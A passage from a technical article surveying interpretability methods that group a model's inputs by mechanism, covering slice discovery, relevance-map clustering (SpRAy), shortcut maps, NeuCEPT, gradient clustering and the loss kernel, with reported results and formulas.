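| Domino | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
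| HiBug2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| K-means | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Spotlight searches the embedding space for dense regions with high loss. HiBug2 generates descriptive attributes and checks the model's accuracy on inputs that share combinations of them. In MetaShift, most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. The task in MNIST-Sum is to add two handwritten digits.

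CB-SLICE has two advantages here that an auditor may not have. It clusters only the errors, while the other methods have to find the small groups among all the pictures, and Konforti and colleagues think this probably explains much of its lead. The concepts that the Waterbirds model learnt also include the background, which somebody had already identified as the shortcut and labelled in every picture, so this isn't really finding groups without being told about them. The method can't be applied directly to an ordinary network, and Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on complete and accurate concept labels.

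Domino's 0.72 on Waterbirds is well below the 1.0 that Yenamandra and colleagues reported. (On an ordinary network, Konforti and colleagues measured 0.53.) The most likely reason for the gap is that the pictures were drawn from different sets. The official validation and test sets have balanced backgrounds, so ten random pictures would include about four landbirds on water and one waterbird on land. Konforti and colleagues took their validation pictures from the training set instead, to avoid giving away the groups. Ten random pictures from that set would include, on average, 0.4 landbirds on water and 0.1 waterbirds on land. An auditor's data will usually be more like the training set, because people can't balance an attribute they haven't noticed.

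Ten pictures are also a very small sample, so Konforti and colleagues report the share of the whole matching slice that belongs to the known group. On Waterbirds, this was 70% for CB-SLICE and 17% for Domino, using the same models as in the table. Domino's top ten pictures represented the group fairly well, but most of its slice was outside the group. Such a slice can provide examples to show an engineer, but it is useless for labelling every input by mechanism.

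### What people conclude from a slice

A slice is just a set of examples until someone describes what they have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's descriptions of slices are true.

They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each, they computed four slices with Domino, four with PlaneSpot (another method that clusters embeddings together with errors) and four with a baseline that drew misclassified photographs at random, making 60 slices in total. The 15 participants were computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each worked through 12 slices without knowing which method produced them, so three people saw each slice.

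For each slice, participants saw the top 20 photographs with the model's errors marked. They described a group of photographs they thought the model did badly on, such as "broccoli on pizza", selected the photographs that matched, and rated how hard the description was to write. This produced 180 hypotheses.

To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to search for other photographs that matched it and confirmed up to 40 of them by hand. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on that kind of object in general. They excluded 44 hypotheses for which they couldn't find 15 matching photographs, which left 136.

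| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Photographs fitting the description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Overall, 70 of the 136 hypotheses were correct, or 51%. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant.

People found the slices from both algorithms easier to describe than the random errors. But the number of photographs that fitted a hypothesis barely correlated with whether it was correct (a correlation of 0.06). Among hypotheses that at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, 60% were correct, compared with 61% for all the slices from the two algorithms.

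Johnson and colleagues suggest that slice-finding algorithms can themselves lead people to wrong conclusions, because they look for errors. Suppose a network misses 30% of stop signs overall, including 30 of 100 in snow. An algorithm that favours errors could return 20 of the 30 snowy failures. Almost anyone who saw those 20 photographs would conclude that the model has trouble with snow, though its error rate there is no higher than its overall rate.

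Participants also disagreed about how to describe the slices. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, and for 30% they gave three different ones. The study was small, and its participants were students looking at everyday photographs, so specialists working on their own data might do better. But the participants were only describing where the model fails, which is comparatively easy to get right. A claim about which mechanism is responsible would need another test in addition to the accuracy check.

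### Grouping language-model text by sparse features

Hard clusters have trouble with inputs like the number 200 in the toy program, which pass two checks at once. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for finding text on which one language model does better than another, therefore uses features that can overlap. It gets them from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a list of activations x as a different list a, and then to rebuild x from it:

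a = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ ≈ W₂a + b₂

where σ is a simple nonlinear function. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps most entries of a at zero. Each entry, called a feature, then tends to become active on text with something recognisable in common, such as mentions of dogs. One text can have many active features, so it can belong to many groups.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used such features to sort the outputs of language models. They fed each text to a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which of about 61,500 labelled features became active anywhere in the text. To cluster texts by one aspect, they kept only the features whose labels related to that aspect. When they clustered 1,000 written solutions to school mathematics problems, ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by topic (money, counting objects, and time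 and distance). Features related to step-by-step reasoning grouped them by style of explanation, for example putting together solutions organised with "first" and "then".

As a check, another language model assigned each text to a cluster using only the cluster descriptions. It put 55% to 75% of the texts back in their original clusters when the clusters came from the reasoning features, and 42% to 98% when they came from ordinary embeddings. The style clusters were new but not reliably cleaner. On 960 synthetic news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and style, the filtered features recovered each aspect more precisely than the alternatives.

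However, the reader is usually a different model from the one that wrote the text. Two models could write the same solution using different internal mechanisms, and the reader would produce identical features for both. The method therefore groups texts without distinguishing the mechanisms that produced them. The CLIP embeddings in Domino have the same weakness.

Jiang and colleagues show how such groups can lead to a claim about the author model. In the training data of Tulu-3, an open language model, they noticed that features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for hope in the responses, which contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". This gave them a hypothesis about when the model adds the phrase, which they tested by running Tulu-3 on new prompts that varied five properties separately. The model had learnt to add the phrase when a problem had several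 parts and involved a character, and it sometimes did so for programming questions too.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, studied nine "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They averaged the model's activations over each sentence of reasoning and trained very small sparse autoencoders on the averages. The autoencoders had at most 50 features, and 5 to 15 in the versions they chose, so that each feature works as a category of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.

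Their checks are unusually thorough. For one model, 14 of the 15 categories matched a human-written label. Retraining that model's autoencoder from five random starting points gave matching features 93.3% of the time, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large autoencoders. But as with k-means, a category can be stable and easy to name without being part of how the model works. Venhoff and colleagues state that sparse autoencoders find directions that explain variance, which need not be the ones that matter causally.

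They therefore added a causal test, using the simpler base model from which each thinking model had been trained. They first trained one vector for each category. As the base model wrote an answer, they compared its next word with the thinking model's. Where the words differed, they added the vector for the thinking model's active category to the base model's activations. For four thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, this closed about 76% of the gap in accuracy between the base and thinking models on mathematics problems, although it changed only 5% to 12% of the words. In the two models they tested with randomly chosen categories, the share of the gap closed fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. So the categories carry information about which kind of step should come next.

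For four models trained instead to imitate another model's reasoning, the same procedure closed only 11% of the gap, even though their categories scored about as well for clarity and consistency. Venhoff and colleagues think imitation gave these models new mechanisms that the base model lacks, but they say their search for vectors may have failed. Either way, good category scores did not predict the result of the causal test. The categories also describe individual sentences, and one answer can contain most of them, so an auditor would still have to decide when two whole answers count as the same.

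### One slice, several mechanisms

Even an accurate slice can mix mechanisms. The bottleneck model of Konforti and colleagues classified about 80% of pictures of landbirds over water correctly, even though the background is the usual explanation for errors on such pictures. In one slice of its errors, the model wrongly predicted a medium-sized bird. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds, as are nearly all of those with a lake behind them. The mistakes in this slice came from the wrong size prediction and the lake together. Changing only the background might correct them, which would make them look like errors caused by the background alone.

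Wrong digit sums can also have different causes. In some errors, the model misread a 3 as a 2 and added correctly. In others, it read two 1s correctly but got the sum wrong, because that pair had nearly always been red in training and these were not. CB-SLICE can separate these faults, which are in different parts of the model, because the concepts are visible, whereas a slice of an ordinary network's wrong sums could contain both.

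The more serious gap is that correct answers like the mallard's can't form a high-error slice. FACTS happens to find one group of them. In a dataset where most birds appear on grass, its slices for the bird class included birds in water and birds at sunset, on which the model's accuracy was about 20%, and birds on grass, on which it was 100%. Yenamandra and colleagues note that the last slice is easy to filter out because of its high accuracy. Filtering it out makes sense when the goal is to find failures, but an auditor should keep it and test it by replacing the grass.

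## Grouping inputs by where the model finds its evidence

An attribution map scores the regions of a single picture, so an auditor can compute one for the mallard on the lake, which a high-error slice would miss because the model classifies it correctly. The maps should highlight the lake for the mallard and the bird for the gull in front of bamboo. If they do, clustering them will separate these two pictures, which the model classifies correctly in different ways.

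### Clustering relevance maps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, called this approach Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. They made their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP takes the model's score for one class and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. If zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the next layer, the relevance of neuron i is

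Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

A neuron with relevance 3 that received contributions of 4 and 2 passes back relevances of 2 and 1. Each step preserves the total relevance, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the class score.

SpRAy then works as follows.

1. Compute a relevance map for every image of one class.
2. Shrink each map to the same small size, such as 20 × 20.
3. Link each map to its nearest neighbours, and write the links as a matrix W, with Wᵢⱼ = 1 for a linked pair and 0 otherwise.
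4. Compute the eigenvalues of L = D − W, where D holds the number of links of each map on its diagonal. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate clusters. Real clusters usually have a few links between them, so the user looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.
5. Show the clusters to a person, who works out what each one has in common.

In the best-known result, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the image. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. The two classifiers did almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 81.6% for the neural network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. But about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a line of text naming the picture's source, and the Fisher vector classifier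 had learnt to use this tag to identify horses. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, it classified the picture as a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network.

Researchers had already noticed the tag by looking at heatmaps one at a time, so SpRAy recovered a known problem. It found four clusters: horses with riders; hurdles and other riding equipment; tags in upright photographs; and tags in wide ones. The photographs themselves formed only one dense cluster, and so did the neural network's heatmaps. The separation therefore came from the Fisher vector classifier and not from how the pictures looked, which is an advantage over clustering CLIP embeddings.

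SpRAy also found a cluster of aeroplane heatmaps that highlighted the padding at the edges of the photographs. The researchers had added this padding because the network needed square inputs, and for aeroplanes it was usually plain blue. Changing how they padded the pictures strongly affected the network's output. People had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

The two tag clusters point to a weakness in SpRAy, because they look like a single mechanism split in two. The split probably occurred because photographs of different shapes put the tag in different parts of the shrunken map. SpRAy could separate two photographs of mallards on lakes in the same way if one bird is on the left and the other on the right. *Ensuring medical AI safety* (2025) describes SpRAy as limited to well-localised biases, and notes that relevance scores from inner layers can be analysed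 too. A person still has to interpret the clusters, even with the current tools that *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (2026) uses to recreate the horse analysis.

### Comparing the audited model with two others

SpRAy doesn't indicate which of its clusters involve a shortcut. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate shortcut evidence from task evidence by training two more models. The idea comes from *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to a dataset as a whole. The newer method keeps a separate result for each image.

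On Waterbirds, the three models would be:

- the audited model, which predicts the kind of bird and may rely on the background
- a reference model, which predicts the kind of bird but has trained on pictures where the background gives no clue to it
- an attribute model, which has trained on the same balanced pictures to predict the background

For each picture, the method computes an attribution map from each model, divides it into a grid of R cells, and ranks the cells by their average attribution. Let u, w and v be the lists of ranks for the audited, reference and attribute models. The shortcut alignment of the picture is

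ρ_shortcut = corr(u − û(w), v − v̂(w))

where û(w) is the best straight-line prediction of u from w, and v̂(w) is the same for v. This is a partial correlation. It measures whether the audited model and the attribute model emphasise the same cells once the reference model's map has been taken into account. Task alignment swaps the roles of the other two models:

ρ_task = corr(u − û(v), w − ŵ(v))

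To find out which cells are responsible, Achara and colleagues standardise the two lists of residuals inside each correlation, giving a and b, and multiply them cell by cell:

cᵢ = aᵢ · bᵢ, with ρ = Σᵢ cᵢ / (R − 1)

The positive values of cᵢ from the shortcut alignment form a shortcut map, and those from the task alignment form a task map. Because cᵢ is a product, it is also positive when both factors are negative, so a blank corner that both models rank lower than expected counts as support. For this reason, Achara and colleagues warn against treating the maps as causal evidence.

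They then join the two maps into one list per picture, scale it to add up to 1, and group the lists with k-means or non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). NMF approximates the whole table of lists, V, as a product:

V ≈ W · H

Each of the K rows of H is a typical pattern, and each row of W gives the amount of each pattern in one picture. No entry can be negative, so patterns can only be added, not subtracted. A picture can belong partly to a bird pattern and partly to a lake pattern, so this method suits cases like the number 200 better than k-means does. Achara and colleagues mostly used eight groups but don't claim that this is the true number of mechanisms.

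### How well the groups find errors

They tested the method on five datasets, after strengthening a correlation in each one's training data. In CelebA, the correlation was between hair colour and gender. In a rebuilt Waterbirds with 10,000 training pictures, it was between the bird and the background, which matched in 98% of the pictures. The other three were CheXpert (fluid around the lungs and the patient's sex), Camelyon17 (tumours in tissue samples and the hospital), and ISIC2019 (melanoma and the collection the photograph came from). For each dataset, they audited a ResNet50 and a ViT, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

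Half of the test pictures served to form the groups and measure the error rate εₖ of each. Every picture in the other half then received a risk score,

risk(x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) · εₖ

where πₖ(x) is the share of group k in the picture. The researchers took the 20% of pictures with the highest scores and counted how many of the model's errors were among them. A random 20% would contain about 20% of the errors.

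| Dataset and network | NMF groups, shortcut and task maps | NMF groups, audited model's maps only | Task alignment score, no groups | Selected pictures shared by two training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ViT | 63.5% | 33.7% | 64.8% | 40% |
| CelebA, ResNet | 59.3% | 57.4% | 63.5% | 41% |
| CheXpert, ViT | 57.1% | 32.6% | 60.8% | 53% |
| CheXpert, ResNet | 40.2% | 30.3% | 43.0% | 39% |
| Waterbirds, ViT | 48.1% | 29.2% | 46.2% | 29% |
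| Waterbirds, ResNet | 73.8% | 69.8% | 79.5% | 48% |
| Camelyon17, ViT | 43.4% | 21.6% | 55.3% | 32% |
| Camelyon17, ResNet | 46.2% | 34.5% | 53.6% | 31% |
| ISIC2019, ViT | 40.2% | 24.6% | 44.2% | 38% |
| ISIC2019, ResNet | 31.5% | 26.1% | 34.5% | 26% |

The groups beat random selection in every case. They also beat groups made from the audited model's maps alone, which is roughly what SpRAy would use, so the two extra models clearly help. However, in nine of the ten cases the auditor would have found more errors by ignoring the groups and picking the pictures with the lowest task alignment. A variant that also grouped on the negative values of cᵢ did slightly better than picking by task alignment in nine cases, although those values don't support either kind of alignment. The groups' usefulness for finding errors is therefore weak evidence that they correspond to mechanisms.

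Task alignment may work so well simply because each map explains the class that its own model predicted. When the audited and reference models give different answers, their maps may differ for that reason alone. An auditor who has a reference model could instead look for pictures on which the two models disagree. Achara and colleagues didn't include this simpler check in their comparison.

The last column of the table gives reason for caution about labeling individual inputs. When the researchers retrained all three models, 26% to 53% of the selected pictures stayed the same, compared with the 20% that two random selections would share. Some change is expected because a retrained model may use different mechanisms, but the change could also be noise from the two helper models. To check, the researchers kept the audited model fixed and retrained one helper at a time. The average patterns hardly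 changed (their cosine similarity was at least 0.94, where 1 means the same pattern). The share of errors found usually stayed similar too, though it fell from 53.9% to 38.5% for the Camelyon17 ResNet when the reference model changed. The researchers didn't report how many individual pictures changed groups, which an auditor would need to know.

### Masking and suppressing the regions

Achara and colleagues also tested whether the regions in their maps affect the model's answers. They measured the gap in accuracy between the data groups where the model does best and worst. If a region contains the shortcut, masking it should narrow this gap. They masked 32 of the 256 cells in each picture, choosing those with the most shortcut evidence, those with the most task evidence, or random ones.

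In a second set of tests, they left the picture alone and changed the features inside the network, multiplying those at location i by

γᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) · (1 + tᵢ)

where sᵢ and tᵢ run from 0 to 1 and measure the shortcut and task evidence there, after removing the overlap between the two maps. Leaving out the second factor gives suppression alone. The table shows how many percentage points the gap narrowed by, using the maps of each picture's groups. A negative number means that it widened.

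| Dataset and network | Mask shortcut cells | Mask task cells | Mask random cells | Suppress shortcut | Suppress shortcut and amplify task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ViT | −4.4 | −50.7 | −8.8 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| CelebA, ResNet | −1.2 | −42.2 | −10.9 | +5.8 | +7.7 |
| CheXpert, ViT | +7.3 | −21.4 | −23.2 | +13.8 | +12.8 |
| CheXpert, ResNet | +5.9 | −5.4 | +5.7 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Waterbirds, ViT | −0.9 | −40.3 | −12.3 | +5.2 | +9.7 |
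| Waterbirds, ResNet | −1.7 | −58.8 | −35.1 | +5.2 | +5.4 |
| Camelyon17, ViT | −7.9 | −11.8 | −4.3 | +1.7 | +3.1 |
| Camelyon17, ResNet | −9.7 | −14.6 | −1.9 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| ISIC2019, ViT | +3.7 | +4.0 | +1.5 | −1.2 | +7.4 |
| ISIC2019, ResNet | −2.2 | −6.7 | −15.2 | −0.5 | +1.0 |

The task maps did fairly well. Masking task cells lowered overall accuracy more than masking random cells in nine of the ten cases, and by 26.5 points for the Waterbirds ResNet. The shortcut maps, which matter more to an auditor, did worse. Masking shortcut cells narrowed the gap in three cases and widened it in seven. In one of the three, the CheXpert ResNet, masking random cells narrowed the gap about as much.

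Masking is a crude test, so these failures don't prove that the shortcut maps are wrong. The bird covers only about 13% of an average Waterbirds picture, and a mask over an eighth of the picture leaves most of the background visible. Masked pictures also look unlike anything the model saw in training. With a finer grid, random masks lowered the Camelyon17 ResNet's accuracy by 24.2 points, while masks over the task cells lowered it by only 6.0.

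Suppressing the shortcut inside the network narrowed the gap in six cases and widened it slightly in four. Adding task amplification narrowed it in all ten, although the smallest gains are well within the variation between training runs. The combined result is weaker evidence about the shortcut, because strengthening the signal from the bird could help even if the shortcut map is wrong. For the ISIC2019 ViT, amplification alone narrowed the gap by 6.4 points, while suppression alone widened it by 1.2.

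Much of the gap also remained. For the Waterbirds ViT, it fell from 41.6 points to 31.9, and to 23.9 after the researchers ran five rounds, recomputing the maps each time. The same procedure widened the CheXpert ResNet's gap by 6.2 points after five rounds.

In all ten cases, the combined intervention worked better with group maps than with one map for the whole dataset. This is the best evidence for the grouping itself, since it shows that the groups capture some real variation between pictures. But nobody checked whether the pictures within a group respond alike when the suspected evidence changes, as they should if they share a mechanism.

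### What the method needs

The auditor has to suspect a particular attribute, label it, and train two more models. The balanced training sets in these experiments had between about 4,700 and 27,800 images. Building a balanced set that large can be impossible when the shortcut rarely fails. The original Waterbirds dataset has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, so a set with four equal data groups would have 224 images.

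An auditor with all these labels can already measure accuracy on each data group. The method also shows where in each picture the shortcut seems to act, one attribute at a time. It can't find a shortcut that nobody suspects. If the auditor trained an attribute model on backgrounds but the classifier was using a photographer's watermark, the comparison would miss it, because no model in it was trained to detect watermarks. Achara and colleagues suggest using slice discovery first to propose attributes, but that would help only with shortcuts that already cause errors. SpRAy needs no such labels, and it found the aeroplane padding without anyone suspecting it.

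### Clustering the neurons that matter

A map of the picture can't separate two mechanisms that use the same pixels, such as one that responds to a bird's shape and another that responds to its colour. In an earlier paper, *NeuCEPT*, Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) looked inside the network to find out whether similar predictions come from the same mechanism. They treated the mechanism as a hidden variable that has a few possible values and determines the pattern of activity in certain "critical" neurons.

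NeuCEPT works backwards from the output. In each layer l, it looks for the set of neurons whose activity carries the most information about the critical neurons in the next layer:

Sₗ = argmax over S of I(Zₗ(S); Zₗ₊₁(Sₗ₊₁))

Here I is mutual information and Zₗ(S) is the activity of the neurons in S. An exact search would take too long, so the algorithm tests each layer directly against the output, with a statistical limit on the share of wrongly chosen neurons. It then clusters the inputs by the activity of the chosen neurons, using k-means or a similar method. A neuron that responds only to brightness shouldn't be chosen, so the clusters are less likely to separate photographs by brightness alone.

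Vu and colleagues also explain why the neurons with the highest attribution scores may be the wrong ones to cluster. A neuron that is strongly active for every goldfish picture contributes a lot to the answer "goldfish" but can't distinguish one of those pictures from another. In the image classifier Inception-v3, they found a neuron that was not among the most active for goldfish but separated pictures of a single fish from pictures of a shoal.

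To test NeuCEPT, the researchers tried to build models with known mechanisms. They trained a small network to recognise the ten handwritten digits, then trained it further to answer only "even" or "odd". They expected it to keep five separate mechanisms for each answer, one per digit. NeuCEPT's clusters matched the digits best when there were five clusters, and the match was weaker in a network trained only on "even" and "odd". The right number of clusters was less clear in a larger network. The test is well designed, but it assumes that the network still uses what it learnt about digits. The network could have kept the digit patterns without using a different mechanism for each digit.

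The NeuCEPT paper also applies the method to CheXNet, a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Overall, 60.6% of CheXNet's pneumonia predictions were correct, but the figure was 36.7% in one cluster of 150 predictions and 91.3% in another of 180. Heatmaps for the less accurate cluster highlighted the edge of the X-ray instead of the lungs. Knowing which predictions are unreliable would be valuable to a hospital. The difference between clusters also suggests that they differ in mechanism, but that depends on whether the heatmaps correctly show what the model relied on.

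### Whether a map shows what the model used

The horse result is convincing mainly because Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the photographs. Without such a test, a map can't show whether the model needs all the evidence it used or only part of it. Suppose a classifier adds 2 points of evidence from the bird to 2 points from the lake, and answers "waterbird" if the total is above a threshold. If the threshold is 1, either source is enough, but if it is 3, the classifier needs both. The map is the same in both cases, with half the relevance on the bird and half on the lake.

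Different attribution methods can also disagree about the same model. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied networks that play Breakout, a video game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. The networks learnt to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall, and LRP gave the tunnel more and more relevance during training, while gradient-based maps gave it none. Clustering the gradient-based maps would probably have missed the strategy.

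One basic check is to scramble the model's weights and see whether the map changes, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed. A map that stays the same can't reflect what the model has learnt. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the data used, and that two common methods passed a modified version of the test. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is correct, since the correct map is generally unknown.

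Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a test closer to an auditor's situation. They planted artefacts in pictures, trained models to rely on them, and checked whether explanations would reveal this to a user who didn't know what to look for. Attribution maps and the two other kinds of explanation they tried were ineffective, especially for artefacts that people can't easily see, such as a blurred background. If a map highlights the background, a user can't tell whether the model responded to the scenery or to the blur. Attribution maps also sometimes indicated a shortcut in models that didn't use one.

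*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be able to detect unknown spurious correlations. Explanations did detect the aeroplane padding, but it was a visible pattern in a fixed place, the easiest kind for a map to show. An auditor can reasonably use clusters of maps to decide which edits to try, including on pictures that the model gets right.

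## Grouping inputs by gradients and by how their losses move together

If a network uses the same weights to process two inputs, a small change to those weights should alter its loss on both. Inputs whose losses respond alike are therefore candidates for the same mechanism group. Grouping inputs this way can in principle separate mechanisms that use the same pixels, which heatmaps cannot do, and it works for text as well as images.

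### Comparing gradients

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues suppose that a language model's ability consists of many separate skills, which they call quanta. They looked for these skills with a method called Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG). In QDG, each example is a passage of text and the token (a word or part of a word) that follows it.

1. For each example, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights.
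2. Divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts.
3. Take the dot product c of every pair, which is the cosine of the angle between them.
4. Convert it to an angular similarity, 1 − arccos(c)/π. This is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0.5 for gradients at right angles and 0 for opposite ones.
5. Apply spectral clustering, which SpRAy uses on heatmaps, with the number of clusters fixed beforehand.

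Suppose a bird classifier had only two weights, one for the background and one for the bird, and four pictures had the gradients A = (3, 0), B = (2, 1), C = (0, 2) and D = (0, 1). Their cosines would be:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.89 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C | 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |

With two clusters, QDG puts A with B and C with D. The second step matters because without it, the dot product of B and C would be 2, the same as that of C and D. B depends on both weights, much as the number 200 passes both checks in the toy program, but it can go into only one group. QDG puts it with A because its gradient is larger on the background weight.

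A gradient also depends on whether the model's answer is right. As with EIIL's slopes, the gradients for the mallard on the lake and the sparrow over the ocean have opposite signs on the background weight, so QDG would treat the two pictures as completely unlike, even though the same mechanism produced both answers. Computing the loss against the model's own answer instead of the true label removes this problem.

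Michaud and colleagues sorted 10,000 tokens into 400 clusters, using a small Pythia model with 19 million weights outside its embeddings. They included only tokens that the model predicted correctly with more than 90% confidence. In most clusters, the model predicted the same token every time. In one of the others, it was continuing a numerical sequence, and the correct tokens were various numbers.

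The researchers judged the clusters by reading them. They found that many, though not all, were coherent, and that the examples usually shared both the token and the reason for it. They didn't quantify this or test it by changing the model. They also checked whether the cluster sizes fell off at the rate their theory predicts, and measured a slope of −1.24 against an expected −1.08, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This comparison tests the theory, and even an exact match would be little evidence about mechanisms.

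QDG also assumes that each token depends on a single skill, which Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic". When they compared models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes, as it would if several skills contributed. Marks and colleagues later used the same clustering method to search for circuits. Their circuit for continuing a numbered list combined two mechanisms, so a cluster that appears to represent one skill may still need splitting.

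### Perturbing the weights

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change at a single setting of the weights. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, make many actual changes and record what happens. Starting from the trained weights w*, they take small training steps with random noise added, which samples weights w from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−βL(w)) · exp(−(γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

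where L is the training loss. The first factor favours weights that still perform well, and the second keeps them near w*. The loss kernel for two inputs z and z′ is the covariance of their losses over these samples:

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)]

Dividing by the two standard deviations gives a correlation, R, which the researchers use for grouping.

The kernel is closely related to QDG's cosine. Let δ = w − w*, let g and g′ be the gradients of the two losses at w*, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For small δ,

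ℓ(z; w) ≈ ℓ(z; w*) + g·δ

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ δᵀHδ

The second line has no first-order term because training has brought the model to a minimum, or close to one. Substituting it into the sampling distribution gives

p(δ) ∝ exp(−½ δᵀ(βH + γI)δ)

This is a normal distribution with covariance (βH + γI)⁻¹. Constants don't affect a covariance, so

K(z, z′) ≈ Cov(g·δ, g′·δ) = gᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g′

The kernel is therefore roughly a dot product of gradients that gives more weight to directions in which the training loss is flat. The damping term γI limits how large those weights can become. When γI is much larger than H, R becomes the plain cosine.

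The weighting can change the groups. Suppose that, in the two-weight classifier, γ is 1 and βH has 15 on its diagonal for the background weight and 0 for the bird weight. The background part of each dot product then counts for a sixteenth as much as before. The correlation between A and B falls from 0.89 to 0.45, and the correlation between B and C rises from 0.45 to 0.89. B therefore changes groups, even though the classifier is the same and B still uses both weights.

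Without the damping, the formula is the classical influence function with its sign reversed. Influence functions estimate how giving one training example more weight would change the loss on another, and some researchers use them to detect anomalies by comparison with trusted examples. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) explains that the undamped version fails in deep networks because many changes to the weights leave the loss the same, so H has no inverse. Sampling avoids the inverse and also captures curvature in the individual losses, which matters when the model fits an input so well that g is almost zero.

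Adam and colleagues prove that the losses on two inputs have zero covariance if the inputs' mechanisms share no weights. The training loss is then a sum of two parts that depend on separate weights, so the sampling distribution splits into two independent factors and the losses vary independently. To test this, they trained a small transformer on addition and division modulo 97 (where numbers wrap around after 96) and computed the kernel for 10,000 problems, half of each kind. Covariances between the two tasks were close to zero, and those within a task were much larger. A two-dimensional map of the correlations showed one cluster for each task.

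This is a fairly easy test. The researchers gave each task its own tokens, so sorting the problems by token would have produced the same two groups. A small third cluster is more interesting because it contained the divisions of zero, which use the same tokens as other divisions but always have the answer 0, so the model can solve them without dividing. However, these problems also share an input and an answer, which might explain why they cluster, and the researchers didn't look inside the model to confirm that it treats them differently.

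In another experiment, closer to what an auditor needs, Adam and colleagues trained the image classifier Inception-v1 with random wrong labels on 1,000 of its training pictures. The classifier had to memorise these labels because nothing in the pictures supports them. The mislabelled pictures formed a separate cluster, and their losses varied about twice as much under perturbation as those of other pictures. Using that variance alone to detect them gave an AUROC of 0.958.

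The results also depend on γ. With a low value, pictures with correlated losses tended to share a colour, whereas with a high value they tended to share a category such as "dog". An auditor who doesn't already know the mechanisms would have trouble deciding which setting is right.

### Similarity that comes from the label or topic

Adam and colleagues found that they could recover the labels of pictures perfectly from ten sampling steps on an untrained network, which has no learnt mechanisms to find. The reason lies in the last layer. For a picture with final embedding h, predicted probabilities p and a label vector y (1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere), the gradient of the loss on the last layer's weights is (p − y)hᵀ. The dot product of two such gradients is

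[(p − y)·(p′ − y′)] × (h·h′)

An untrained network with 1,000 classes gives each class a probability of about 0.001. The first factor is then about 0.999 if the labels match and −0.001 if they don't, so pictures with the same label count as similar however the network processes them. The same effect may partly explain why most QDG clusters share an output token.

Researchers often leave the last layer out of gradient comparisons for this reason. That helps, but the gradients of earlier layers also contain p − y, because the error signal passes back through the last layer. Adam and colleagues instead removed the links between pictures with the same label before drawing their ImageNet maps. An auditor can't do this, because the pairs that matter most get the same answer for different reasons, like the mallard on the lake and the gull in front of bamboo.

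Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, show that a related signal can split examples with the same token. For each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, they compute a susceptibility,

χ = −Cov[φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)]

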